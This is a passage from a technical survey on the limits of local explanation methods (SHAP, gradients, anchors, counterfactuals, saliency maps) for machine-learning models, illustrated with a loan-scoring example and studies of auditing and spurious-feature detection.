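new relevance of i = old relevance of i − average of t over the baseline

Changing the size or sign of t can give feature i any relevance score. By doing this for every feature, we can give the same scores to two models, one for which the correct answer is yes and one for which it is no. A rule that uses only these scores must answer yes with the same probability p for both models. Its true-positive rate is therefore at most p and its true-negative rate at most 1 − p, which proves the result.

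The loan model's distance penalty is a term of this kind. When one in ten past applicants lived at distance 1, the penalty gave A's distance a Shapley value of 0.1, although moving A anywhere within 0.9 of a branch changes nothing. The Shapley value would be 0.5 if the lender made the penalty five times as steep, and −0.1 if the lender replaced the original penalty with an equally large bonus. Neither change would affect A's score or the result of moving A anywhere within 0.9 of a branch.

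The theorem doesn't cover occlusion because occlusion doesn't satisfy completeness. A similar alteration can still mislead people who use occlusion, because the result depends on the model's score at the stand-in value.

### A case with one feature

Bilodeau and colleagues also show that the problem doesn't require a strangely shaped model. Consider

f(x) = a·x² − x

at the input x = 1, where a is a number fixed by training. Suppose that in the baseline data x is −1 in three cases out of ten, 1 in another three and 0 in the remaining four. Its mean is then 0 and its mean square is 0.6, so the average score over the baseline is 0.6a. The score at x = 1 is a − 1. As there is only one feature, completeness gives it the whole difference:

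relevance of x = (a − 1) − 0.6a = 0.4a − 1

The slope at x = 1 is 2a − 1.

| a | Relevance score | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.6 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 5 |

At a = 1 the relevance score is negative, but raising x from 1 to 1.1 raises the model's score from 0 to 0.11. The relevance is negative because the baseline cases at x = −1 score 2, which lifts the baseline average to 0.6. At a = 2.5 the relevance score is zero, but the slope is the second steepest in the table.

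The signs disagree whenever a lies between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens about 30% of the time if a follows a standard normal distribution. The relevance score therefore gives the correct direction in about 70% of cases. Always predicting that raising x lowers the output would do almost as well, because the slope is negative in 69% of cases.

A user who knew that the model had this form could do far better by calculating a from the relevance score and then the slope from a. Any score above −0.8 would mean that the slope was positive. This inference requires knowing what kind of function produced the score. The theorem rules out such knowledge by assuming a rich set of models.

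### Why the gradient can succeed

If a term is zero everywhere near the input, its slope there is also zero, so adding it to the model leaves the gradient unchanged. The theorem doesn't apply to the gradient because the gradient isn't complete, meaning its scores don't have to add up to the difference between the model's output at the input and its output at a distant baseline.

If the slope for a feature is positive, a small enough increase in the feature raises the score, simply because of what a slope is. How small the increase has to be depends on how sharply the model curves. For a smooth model whose curvature is never larger than M, the slope gives the right direction for every change smaller than

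2 × (size of the slope) / M

In the example with a = 1, the slope is 1 and the curvature is 2, so the slope is reliable for changes smaller than 1. Lowering x by exactly 1, to 0, leaves the score unchanged.

No fixed step is small enough for the gradient to predict the effect of a change in every model. If the loan score includes the small ripple 0.001·sin(10,000·distance), a step of about 0.0003 can return the ripple to its starting value, and a slightly larger step then moves the score the other way. Günther and colleagues find that if a model could be any differentiable function, its gradient rules out nothing about its other predictions. The gradient becomes informative when the model's slopes and curvature are known to be low.

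### Results on trained networks

To look beyond the worst case, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested how well relevance scores indicated the networks' behaviour at 20 test examples. Simple methods that depend only on the model near the input did better than complete and linear methods in some settings, but every method was close to chance in others.

We would expect the first result from the theory. The second matters more in practice because it means that replacing SHAP with a gradient isn't a general remedy. One likely reason is that users often ask about changes larger than the range over which the slope holds, where a local method has no special advantage.

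In Xie and Al-Moubayed's test on GPT-2, no method predicted the direction of an internal feature's effect. This also suggests that relevance scores can mispredict the effect of a change, but it is weaker evidence because the scores explained a separate network.

### Looking at many relevance scores

A user might try comparing the relevance scores of many people. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2026) discusses a doctor who uses a model that predicts heart disease. Age has a SHAP value of −0.22 for a patient aged 43 and about zero for a patient aged 53. The doctor might conclude that the model would predict a higher risk for the 43-year-old if that patient were older.

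This reasoning works for a model with one feature. In the example above, the relevance score at any x is a·x² − x − 0.6a, which is the model's curve moved down by a constant. A plot of relevance scores against x therefore has the same slope as the model everywhere, although a single score can have the wrong sign. The same is true of any additive model, where each feature's Shapley value depends only on that feature.

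When features interact, a change in one feature can change its Shapley value by a different amount than the score. Suppose the score is x·y, and the two features are independent and average zero in the baseline. Each feature's Shapley value is then x·y/2. If y is 1 and x rises from 1 to 2, the score rises by 1, but the Shapley value of x rises by only 0.5 because the Shapley value of y also rises by 0.5. If the other features' Shapley values fall by more than the changed feature's rises, the score falls, so the plot of the changed feature's Shapley value points in the wrong direction.

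Günther and colleagues plotted the SHAP values of age for one patient and the 50 most similar patients, and the values appeared to rise with age. But when they varied only that patient's age, the predicted risk fell as age increased. Among the patients in this group who had chest pain during exercise, the SHAP value for that symptom ranged from 0.3 to 0.5, so it must depend on other features, possibly including age.

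They also prove a partial guarantee. Suppose that within a group of similar patients, those with the same value of a feature also have nearly the same SHAP value for it. If the variance of these SHAP values is at most ε for each of the d features, an additive model matches the original in that group with a mean squared error of at most d²·ε. With ten features and a variance of 0.0001, the bound is 0.01, or a typical error of up to 0.1. That is large for a predicted probability, so the guarantee is useful only when the SHAP values are very consistent.

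### Are trained models worst cases?

The construction in the proof can make relevance scores mislead, but a lender has no obvious reason to use a model like that. Taimeskhanov and Garreau provide a condition under which the worry largely disappears. They consider methods that are complete and linear, give zero to features the model ignores, and change only a little when the model changes a little. For features between 0 and 1, any such method gives relevance scores close to

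slope × (feature − baseline)

and the difference is at most L·d·M/2, where d is the number of features, M is the model's largest curvature, and L measures how strongly the method reacts to changes in the model. If the model is nearly linear, dividing by the difference from the baseline recovers the slopes, as it did for applicant C.

This answer works for tabular data with few features and a gently curving model. It helps much less with images, because the bound grows with the number of features. Taimeskhanov and Garreau extend the theorem to ReLU networks by smoothing out their corners, but a slightly rounded corner has very high curvature, which makes the bound too loose to rule out much. They see the result as evidence that completeness and the related conditions are too restrictive, rather than as a defence of the usual methods, because these conditions force every method to resemble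 gradient × input and perhaps to share its faults.

Günther and colleagues answer the objection about worst cases from the user's point of view. A bank may be unlikely to use an odd decision function, but an applicant can't rule it out, because the explanation would look the same either way. Their earlier work adds that explanations can be uninformative even for ordinary families of models, such as decision trees of unlimited depth, so the problem isn't confined to contrived functions.

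Relevance scores can also mispredict the effect of a change in very simple models, for another reason. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that one number per feature can't describe even a simple function in which a single group of features works together. It contrasts this with the impossibility result of Bilodeau and colleagues, which assumes complex functions with many linear pieces. For example, if a model returns 1 when two words are both present and 0 otherwise, a score of 0.5 for each word suggests that removing one would halve the output, but it would fall to 0. The paper instead gives a relevance score to the group.

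The reply about worst cases is therefore reasonable when someone has checked that the model is smooth or nearly additive around the person concerned. Without white-box access, this check requires querying the model, and the same queries could often answer the user's question directly.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users first state precisely what they want to know, then run the model on changed inputs and look at the results. To find out whether a raise of 0.05 would help applicant A, we query the model with income 0.65 and get 0.9 instead of 0.8. This takes two queries, counting the original, and requires no assumption about the baseline.

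Answering questions about changing several features together takes more queries. Trying three values of each of ten features in every combination takes 59,049 queries, and with twenty features it takes about 3.5 billion. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that their procedure takes about 20,000 queries for ten features, and this number grows exponentially with the number of features. Exact Shapley values for ten features take about as many queries, because there are 1,024 masks, and averaging each over 20 people from the baseline data takes 20,480 queries.

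The explanation cards that Günther and colleagues propose combine both approaches. The provider plots the SHAP values of similar patients, then varies the age of every patient in the group and adds lines for the largest and smallest changes in the prediction. If the lines are close together, the doctor can use the plot to judge the effect of age. If they are far apart, as in the case where the predicted risk fell, the doctor can see from the card that the plot doesn't show this effect. Most of the useful information about the effect of a change comes from the added queries, and a doctor who only wanted to know about one patient could do without the SHAP values.

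Querying the model directly with a changed input also has limits. It shows what the model would return for a patient who is ten years older and otherwise identical, but real patients' blood pressure and other measurements change as they age. The results also cover only the changes that someone has tried.

Users can also misread the results of direct queries. Participants in the credit card study also saw curves showing how an applicant's score would change as one feature varied and the others stayed fixed. Some participants treated the shape of a curve as evidence of how important the feature was. Giving them more explanations, on a dashboard or through a chatbot, didn't reliably correct such mistakes. Xuan and colleagues then built a chatbot that explains why the current explanation can't support the user's conclusion before offering one that can answer the question. In an online study with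 316 people, this chatbot made participants significantly better at recognising unsupported conclusions, both for relevance scores and for the curves.

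## What local explanations leave unknown about a model

People querying the loan model may not think to test for its distance penalty. Gradients usually don't reveal it either, because the slope for distance is zero for every applicant who lives less than 0.9 from a branch.

If none of the reference applicants live beyond 0.9, SHAP gives A's distance a relevance of zero, despite the penalty. If 5% of them live at distance 1, the relevance is 0.05, but that doesn't show that there is a penalty. A lender that instead added 0.1 to the scores of the nearest half of its applicants would produce the same relevance, because A would gain 0.1 and the average applicant 0.05.

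Explaining more applicants helps only if the rule applies to at least one of them. Suppose one applicant in 10,000 lives beyond 0.9. The probability that 1,000 randomly chosen applicants include none of them is 0.9999^1000, or about 0.90, and in that case the slope for distance is zero in all 1,000 gradients. A 95% chance of including at least one requires explaining about 30,000 applicants. Explaining one applicant who lives beyond 0.9 would reveal the penalty, since the slope for distance would be −10.

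### What an explanation rules out

Günther and colleagues define precisely what it means to learn something from an explanation. For applicant A, their definition works as follows:

1. A starts with a family of models that the lender might be using, such as all linear formulas or all decision trees.
2. A's score rules out every model in the family that would not give A 0.8.
3. The explanation rules out every remaining model that would have produced a different explanation for A.
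4. We draw a random sample of other applicants and list the combinations of scores that the models left after step 2 could give them. The explanation is informative if there is some chance of drawing a sample for which step 3 has made one of these combinations impossible.

Suppose A wrongly believes that the lender uses a linear formula, with one slope per feature and a constant. Given only A's own score of 0.8, the formula could be one that gives everybody 0.8. Once A learns that the gradient is (2, −1, 0), the constant has to be 0.8 − 1.2 + 0.4 = 0. If the formula were linear, A could now work out every other applicant's score, so no explanation could be more informative. But A would predict 0.8 for an applicant with the same finances at distance 1, whose actual score is −0.2.

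An explanation can be faithful without being informative. One that repeats A's score is faithful but rules out no model that gives A that score. The gradient of a decision tree is almost as uninformative, because it is zero wherever it exists. A gradient of zero for A rules out only trees that split at exactly A's income, debt or distance. Moving such a split by a small enough amount gives a tree that is consistent with the explanation and scores any given finite sample of other applicants the same way.

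The definition is easy to meet, because an explanation only has to restrict the scores in some region where applicants might fall, however small, even if nobody can work out what the restriction is. Günther and colleagues therefore consider meeting the definition necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation.

### Results for four kinds of explanation

Whether an explanation passes depends mostly on how complicated the model might be. The table summarises the theorems.

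| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model must be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function, even with a limit on its slopes | A function with limits on its slopes and its curvature |
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
| Anchor, imperfect precision | A tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
| Anchor, perfect precision | None of the families studied | A tree, even of unlimited depth |
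| Some counterfactual | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | A tree of limited depth |
| Closest counterfactual | None of the families studied | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function |

The negative results have similar proofs. The proof for gradients starts with any smooth model g that gives A the right score but may have the wrong gradient there, and a finite sample of other applicants. None of them coincides with A, so some small ball around A excludes them all. Inside the ball, we can replace g with the lender's real model near A and join the two smoothly. The new model has the right score and gradient at A, and it gives everyone in the sample the same score as g did. Knowing the gradient at A therefore rules out none of g's predictions for the sample.

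This argument also applies to SHAP, even though SHAP depends on the model's behaviour far from A. SHAP explains A using mixtures, such as A's income with somebody else's debt and distance. Apart from the scores of these mixtures, A's SHAP values depend only on the average score. If features vary continuously, a random applicant almost never has exactly A's income, debt or distance, so the mixtures don't coincide with real applicants. A deep tree can therefore put a tiny box around each person in the sample and give that person any score, without changing the mixtures' scores. It can then adjust the scores in some other region to restore the average.

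This result holds even for an additive model if each feature's contribution can be a deep tree. The SHAP value for income then shows how much A's income contributes compared with the average contribution, but an income of 0.601 could contribute a completely different amount. The proof relies on continuous features. It doesn't work for a table with coarse features, such as the number of children, because many applicants share a value with A.

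An anchor applies to a whole region, but its precision doesn't show where in that region the exceptions are. The rule "income at least 0.6 and debt at most 0.4" had a precision of 96% when 4% of the sampled applicants lived at distance 1. For any finite sample of people in the region, a deep tree can put the exceptions in tiny boxes around any of them, so every combination of decisions for those people remains possible.

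Adding "distance at most 0.93" to the rule makes its precision perfect if the lender approves scores of 0.5 or more. A then knows that everybody who satisfies the rule gets the loan, and the mention of distance is a clue about the model. But a program that estimates precision from a sample of queries can't establish that the precision is perfect.

Any counterfactual shows the decision at one other point, but a sufficiently complicated model could decide differently right beside it. The closest one also shows that every input nearer to A gets the same decision as A. If several features may change at once, A's closest counterfactual has an income just below 0.48 and a debt just above 0.46. It is about 0.134 away, so everybody closer to A than that gets the loan. This doesn't reveal the penalty, which first leads to a rejection at distance 0.93, 0.73 away from A.

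Programs that search for counterfactuals are rarely guaranteed to find the closest one. Even the closest change to a single feature establishes the decision only for people who differ from A in one feature and match A in all the others.

The theorems for gradients, SHAP and counterfactuals also hold for any finite number of explanations. With 1,000 gradients, the proof uses 1,000 small balls instead of one. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that this result is surprising, because people often combine many explanations to understand a whole model.

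The result for anchors also requires that the anchors don't overlap. Suppose one anchor covers 1,000 applicants with 40 exceptions (96% precision), and another covers 800 of the same applicants, also with 40 exceptions (95% precision). All 40 exceptions must be among the 800, so the two anchors together imply that the lender approves every one of the other 200, although neither anchor is perfect by itself.

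### When a gradient is informative

A gradient becomes informative when the recipient knows how fast it can change. Suppose the slope for one feature is 2, and the gradient changes by at most 4 for every unit that the input moves. The slope can't fall below 2 − 4 × 0.5 = 0 within 0.5 of the input, so it stays positive closer than that. Raising the feature by 0.5 adds at least

2 × 0.5 − (4/2) × 0.5² = 0.5

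to the score. This conclusion is certain, and it applies to inputs that nobody has queried.

Limiting the slopes alone isn't enough, because the model can still have tiny ripples. Günther and colleagues show how serious this problem is using models that stay very close to a linear formula. One gradient and one score completely determine an exactly linear model, but if the model may differ from a linear formula by up to 0.001, the gradient is uninformative, because the slope at that point could come entirely from a ripple.

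Two ordinary queries do better than the gradient in that case. If we raise income by 0.1 and divide the change in score by 0.1, the ripples can distort the answer by at most 0.002/0.1 = 0.02. The gradient is more precise, but that doesn't help here because the gradient measures the model over too small a distance.

A provider could also state how stable the gradient is around a person. Person A, for example, would learn that the gradient is (2, −1, 0) and that it doesn't change within a distance of 0.05. This determines the score of everybody within 0.05 of A, even if the model is very complicated elsewhere. Günther and colleagues prove that such an extended explanation is informative without any limit on the model's overall curvature. However, establishing the radius takes more analysis than computing one gradient, and the recipient has to trust the result.

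Amoukou and Brunel start from regions rather than individuals. They aim to divide the inputs so that the model behaves the same way for all observations in a region. For the loan model, this could separate applicants whose scores reach the cap from those whose scores don't. It could also isolate the people beyond 0.9, but only if the data contain some.

### Locality and access are separate limits

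Neither a gradient at A nor queries near A reveal the penalty, because both describe the model only close to one applicant. Having only query access is a separate limit that makes each gradient harder to obtain. A person with full access can find the penalty by reading the formula, but not by computing A's gradient.

Somebody who can choose the inputs can learn much more from gradients, as long as the model belongs to a simple family. Twelve gradients are then enough to find the penalty, which 1,000 random ones would probably miss. We first compute the gradient for a person with A's finances at distance 0 and again at distance 1. The results are (2, −1, 0) and (2, −1, −10), so the formula must change in between. At 0.5 the gradient is still (2, −1, 0), so the change lies between 0.5 and 1. Nine more halvings locate it to within about 0.001. Subtracting the gradient at 0 from the gradient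 at 1 gives (0, 0, −10), which is the slope of the penalty.

Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, use gradients to copy an entire neural network. Their theorem covers networks with one hidden layer of h ReLUs, which are linear within each of many regions. The gradient changes wherever a ReLU switches on or off. The algorithm searches for these changes along a random line, and the difference between the gradients on either side of a change gives the weights of one ReLU, except for their sign. A further 2h queries provide enough equations to find the signs.

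The number of gradients needed to recover a network's weights grows roughly as h·log h, where h is the number of ReLUs, and doesn't depend on the number of features, d. Using scores alone takes about d times as many queries. For example, a network with 1,000 features and 100 ReLUs has 100,100 weights. A score provides one number, while a gradient together with a score provides 1,001, so recovering the weights takes at least 100 queries with gradients and about 100,000 without them.

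The search succeeds because each ReLU in a one-layer network switches along a flat boundary that extends across the whole input space, so a long enough line almost always crosses it. A deeper network can have a rule that applies only inside a small enclosed region that a line can miss. Milli and colleagues leave deeper networks as an open question in their theory. In experiments on digits and small photographs, they trained a copy to match observed gradients, which took far fewer queries than using outputs alone. Such a copy can still lack a rule that none of the queries triggered.

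If the model could be any differentiable function, choosing the inputs doesn't help to reconstruct it, because the proof by Günther and colleagues holds for any finite set of points, however cleverly someone picks them. Knowing that the model has a simple form makes reconstruction possible.

### Checking a provider's explanations

The explanations discussed so far have all been correct, but a provider that controls both the model and its explanations can bias the explanations in its own favour. Popoola and Sheppard (2026) conclude in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that methods for explaining finished models can't certify that a model reasons fairly.

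Applicants who don't trust a lender could pool their decisions and explanations and check whether the two are consistent. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, work out how much data this takes. They treat a local explanation as a region around the applicant and a simple rule that should match the model's decisions there. An anchor has this form, and a gradient can be read as a linear rule inside a small ball. SHAP doesn't have this form because it defines neither a region nor a rule.

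The auditor receives a random sample of people, with a decision and an explanation for each, and estimates how many of the explanations are bad. An explanation is bad if its rule disagrees with the model for more than a chosen share of the people in its region. To check one person's explanation, the auditor therefore needs other people in its region.

Such people are rarer when the regions are smaller. Suppose all combinations of income, debt and distance are equally common. A's anchor, "income at least 0.6 and debt at most 0.4", covers 16% of applicants, so the auditor can check it with a modest sample. A ball of radius 0.05 around A contains about one applicant in 1,900. With ten features instead of three, a ball of that radius would contain about one in four trillion.

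Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that an auditor with only a few people in each region cannot always make up for this by combining weak evidence from many regions. For any auditing method, they construct a model and a set of explanations for which a handful of people in a region provides no information about whether that region's explanation is bad. If the smallest region contains a fraction λ of the population, the auditor needs roughly 1/λ people, and with fewer the estimate is wrong at least a third of the time. They also give a method for which a sample proportional to 1/λ is enough, so the size of the regions largely determines how hard the audit is.

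Accurate explanations may have to use tiny regions. In an example with d features, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg place the data on three spheres with the same centre and almost the same radius. The model gives one label to the middle sphere and the other to the inner and outer ones. They prove that a linear explanation for any point on the outer sphere is either wrong for at least a sixth of the data in its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of all the data. A large region contains so much of the curved middle sphere that no flat boundary can separate it from the others. The coverage limit is a ninth of the data with three features and about one part in 3.5 billion with 21.

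The gaps between the spheres depend on d and are chosen to make the example work, so the problem may be less severe in real data. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg expect the regions to be extremely small for photographs, since the linear rule implied by one picture's saliency map would work on almost no other natural picture. This is plausible, but they support it with published examples, not measurements. They consider anchors easier to audit on tables with few features.

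Part of the difficulty comes from the auditor's restricted access. An auditor who can choose queries can invent applicants near A instead of waiting for real ones. By a standard bound, 738 random queries inside an anchor's region are enough to estimate its precision to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, however few real people fall there. But these queries only test the explanation where it already applies. Every query inside A's small ball could agree with A's gradient, and the penalty would still be unknown.

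Cryptography can help recipients trust an explanation of a model they can't inspect. *ExpProof* (2025) describes a protocol in which the provider commits to one fixed model without revealing it, then uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that it computed a LIME explanation correctly from that model. This prevents the provider from inventing the explanation or switching models between customers. The explanation is still local, so it can omit as much about the model as it would without the proof.

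### Explanations that shorten an audit

Some explanations greatly reduce the number of queries an audit needs. Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022), in *XAudit*, study an auditor who wants to know whether a model's decisions depend on a particular feature, such as sex. The auditor looks for two inputs that differ only in that feature and get different decisions. If a fraction ε of all such pairs get different decisions, random testing finds one with probability 1 − δ after about

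(1/ε) × ln(1/δ)

pairs. For a fraction of one in 10,000 and a probability of 95%, this is about 30,000 pairs, the same number as in the search for somebody who lives beyond 0.9.

For a linear classifier, one closest counterfactual replaces all of this testing. The shortest way to change a linear classifier's decision is to move at right angles to its boundary, so the change in each feature is proportional to that feature's weight. Under the loan model, A's closest counterfactual lowers income by 0.12, raises debt by 0.06 and leaves distance unchanged. If the model were linear, this would prove that distance has no weight. But the model rejects an applicant with A's finances at distance 1. An auditor who wrongly assumed the model was linear would conclude from a single query that it does not depend on distance.

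Anchors help less reliably, because in the worst case a truthful anchor gives no information beyond the decision itself. With more typical anchors, however, Yadav and colleagues needed fewer than half as many queries to learn a linear classifier of incomes to a given accuracy.

For decision trees, the explanation is the path of yes-or-no tests that led to the decision. The auditor checks whether the feature appears in the path. If it doesn't, the auditor changes the input so that it fails one of the tests and reaches another part of the tree. The table shows the average, over 1,000 runs, of the number of queries needed to find that a tree used the feature.

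| Data and feature | Tree depth | Nodes in the tree | Queries with paths | Queries with random testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income, gender | 9 | 188 | 11 | 248 |
| Adult Income, gender | 15 | 1,158 | 10 | 160 |
| Credit Default, sex | 9 | 234 | 17 | 176 |
| Credit Default, sex | 15 | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |
| Covertype, wilderness area | 7 | 119 | 2 | 17 |
| Covertype, wilderness area | 15 | 4,196 | 2 | 9 |

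These results are compatible with the theorems about uninformative explanations. A path gives the exact conditions under which the tree returns the same decision, so it is an anchor with perfect precision. The auditor also knows that the model is a tree and uses the previous paths to choose each query. Establishing that a tree never uses a feature takes longer because the auditor has to explore the whole tree, so the number of queries grows in proportion to the number of nodes.

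The savings also depend on the provider giving honest explanations. If the auditor has to check an anchor's precision first, the check can take more queries than the anchor saves. Estimating the precision to within five percentage points takes the 738 queries mentioned above, while random testing would find a feature that matters in 5% of pairs after about 60 pairs. Yadav and colleagues therefore recommend testing without anchors when the provider is likely to lie. If the provider answers every query from a substitute model, querying cannot reveal this, so they suggest that a trusted third party hold the model.

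### The length of a complete explanation

Nothing about the loan model would remain unknown to somebody who had its formula, which fits on one line. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove that models for complicated tasks can't have such short complete explanations if they perform well. They call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program can calculate the probability of every output from it, as precisely as anybody wants. Leaving out small terms, their inequality is

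average surprise at the correct outputs + average length of the explanation ≥ average complexity of the correct outputs

The surprise is low when the model gives the correct outputs a high probability. The complexity of an output is the length of the shortest program that produces it from the input. If the correct outputs are complex and the model predicts them well, the explanation must be long. The result also covers explanations of a model's internal states, since these can be treated as extra outputs.

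Nobody can calculate this complexity in general, so the theorem doesn't give a minimum length for any particular system. It also doesn't apply to explanations that are only partly faithful, which include those from every relevance method. Finding out whether distance ever affects a loan decision doesn't require a complete explanation, and the theorem doesn't show that this question is hard to answer.

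### Certainty and probability

Günther and colleagues study what a recipient can conclude with certainty. The altered models in their proofs, like those of Bilodeau and colleagues, only have to be possible, not likely. Günther and colleagues leave conclusions that hold with high probability to future research. Their theorems cover only tabular data, not text or language models.

If the gradients of all 1,000 random applicants in the example give distance a slope of zero, an auditor cannot rule out any model with certainty, but can be fairly confident that fewer than 0.3% of all applicants have a nonzero slope for distance. If the share were 0.3% or more, a random sample of 1,000 would include no such applicant less than 5% of the time.

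That is useful to know, and it comes from the random sampling rather than from any assumption about the model's form. But if the lender has a million customers, the scores of almost 3,000 of them could still depend on distance. The result also describes only slopes, not how important distance is. If the lender used a decision tree, every slope would be zero even if most decisions depended on distance.

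Günther and colleagues also accept that uninformative explanations can be useful for exploring data or debugging code, where an occasional wrong conclusion does little harm. The researchers couldn't conclude anything about the newsgroup classifier's other predictions from the word "Posting" in LIME's explanation, but they had something specific to check. A developer who suspects that word can delete it from a few hundred posts and count how many predictions change.

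## Searching many local explanations for unknown flaws

To find other faults like the one LIME exposed with the word "Posting", a developer could explain many predictions and look for features that shouldn't matter. This search can succeed even though, as Günther and colleagues prove, no finite number of gradients or SHAP values gives certainty about an unrestricted model's other predictions.

### People judging a flawed classifier

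Ribeiro and colleagues trained a bad classifier on purpose to see whether explanations would expose it. They trained it on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise.

Twenty-seven students who had taken a graduate course in machine learning saw ten predictions from a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies. Eight predictions were right, but the classifier mistook a wolf without snow for a husky and a husky in snow for a wolf. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then answered again after seeing LIME's explanations of the same ten predictions.

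| Students out of 27 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 | 3 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 | 25 |

This is a clear success, but the conditions were easy. Half of the photographs contained snow, and nearly half of the students had guessed the answer without any explanation. The study also had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from looking at the pictures a second time.

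*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a later study that used the same kind of husky and wolf pictures and controlled for the possibility that any explanation makes people pay more attention. Some participants received explanations with no useful information. These made people worse at predicting the classifier's decisions, so extra attention is unlikely to account for the benefit of good explanations.

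The newsgroup classifier is a more realistic case because nobody planted its fault. Ribeiro and colleagues compared it with a version trained on the same posts with many of the misleading words removed. The original was more accurate on held-out posts (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on web pages about the same two subjects (57.3% against 69.0%). Crowd workers with no expertise in machine learning saw explanations of a few posts and usually chose the classifier that did better on the web pages, even though it had lower test accuracy. Other workers marked words to delete from the training data. After three rounds, which took under 11 minutes in total, the retrained classifiers did much better on the web pages.

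Explanations can also make people trust a model that they should reject. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) describes a crowdsourced experiment in which participants saw explanations of a discriminatory model with one of three levels of "trust junk", material that can raise trust without justifying it. According to the title, the trust junk led to unjustified support for the model.

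### Clustering relevance maps

Studying thousands of saliency maps one by one is impractical, so Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used a program to sort them first. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.) They examined a neural network and a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model, on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes. The two classifiers recognised horses about equally well, with average precision of 81.6% and 80.5%.

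The network's relevance maps highlighted the horse and rider, while the older model's often highlighted the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright mark. The researchers confirmed the fault by editing pictures. When they removed the mark from a horse photograph, the older model no longer recognised the horse, and when they added it to a photograph of a sports car, the model classified the picture as a horse.

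They had found the mark by looking at individual maps. Their sorting method, spectral relevance analysis, works as follows:

1. Compute a map for every image of a class with layer-wise relevance propagation.
2. Shrink each map to the same small grid, such as 20 by 20 cells.
3. Link each map to the few maps most similar to it.
4. Look for groups of maps with many links inside the group and few to the rest.

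To estimate the number of groups, the program builds a matrix from the links. The matrix has one eigenvalue of exactly zero for each completely separate group, and nearly separate groups give eigenvalues close to zero. If the three smallest are close to zero and the fourth is much larger, there are probably three groups.

For the older model's horse pictures, the method found four groups of maps. One highlighted the horse and rider, one highlighted hurdles, and two highlighted the copyright mark. The method also revealed that the neural network relied partly on the borders of aeroplane pictures. The network needs square images, so the researchers had filled the empty strips by copying the pixels at the edge, which for aeroplanes mostly produced plain blue. They had missed the network's use of these borders when they inspected maps from all 20 classes by eye. Filling the strips with random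 noise instead lowered the aeroplane score sharply, which confirmed that the borders mattered.

The copyright mark formed two groups because it sits in a different place in upright and wide photographs. The method compares maps cell by cell, so a mark that could appear anywhere might not form a group. A fault that affects three images out of thousands probably wouldn't either. Once the program finds a group, a person still has to work out what its maps have in common and whether that is a fault.

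### Flaws that nobody suspects

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations help someone who doesn't know what to look for. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and planted a spurious feature (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) in one class of the training images. To check that a model relied on the feature, they added it to images that the model had put in other classes. The model counted as flawed if more than 85% of these images switched to the class with the planted feature, and as sound if fewer than 10% switched for every class and every planted feature.

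They then compared the models' saliency maps with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. The table shows the similarity for images that contain the tag, with the flawed model first and the sound model second. Identical maps would score 1.

| Method | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
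| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

The maps of the flawed models highlight the tag, but so do those of the sound models, and for dogs there is hardly any difference. A bright tag on a map therefore doesn't show that the model relies on it. The similarity measure scores areas where both maps are blank as perfect matches, so comparing the two numbers in a cell is safer than interpreting either one alone.

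*Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) found something similar with sound, using recordings with coughs added so that a model would use them to recognise an emotion. The explanations located the coughs well, with an average AUC of 0.92 (the chance that a moment inside a cough ranks above a moment outside it). Explanations of a model trained on the original recordings also gave a cough some relevance. This may be correct, since the model's training data probably contained few coughs and an unfamiliar sound can disturb its scores.

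A saliency map can't highlight the tag in an image that doesn't contain it. Adebayo and colleagues found that maps of such images didn't reveal the fault, even though the maps differed somewhat between flawed and sound models. None of the methods worked reliably for the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown spurious features.

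Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They warned only one of the two groups about possible spurious features. The table shows the median answers.

| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
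| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

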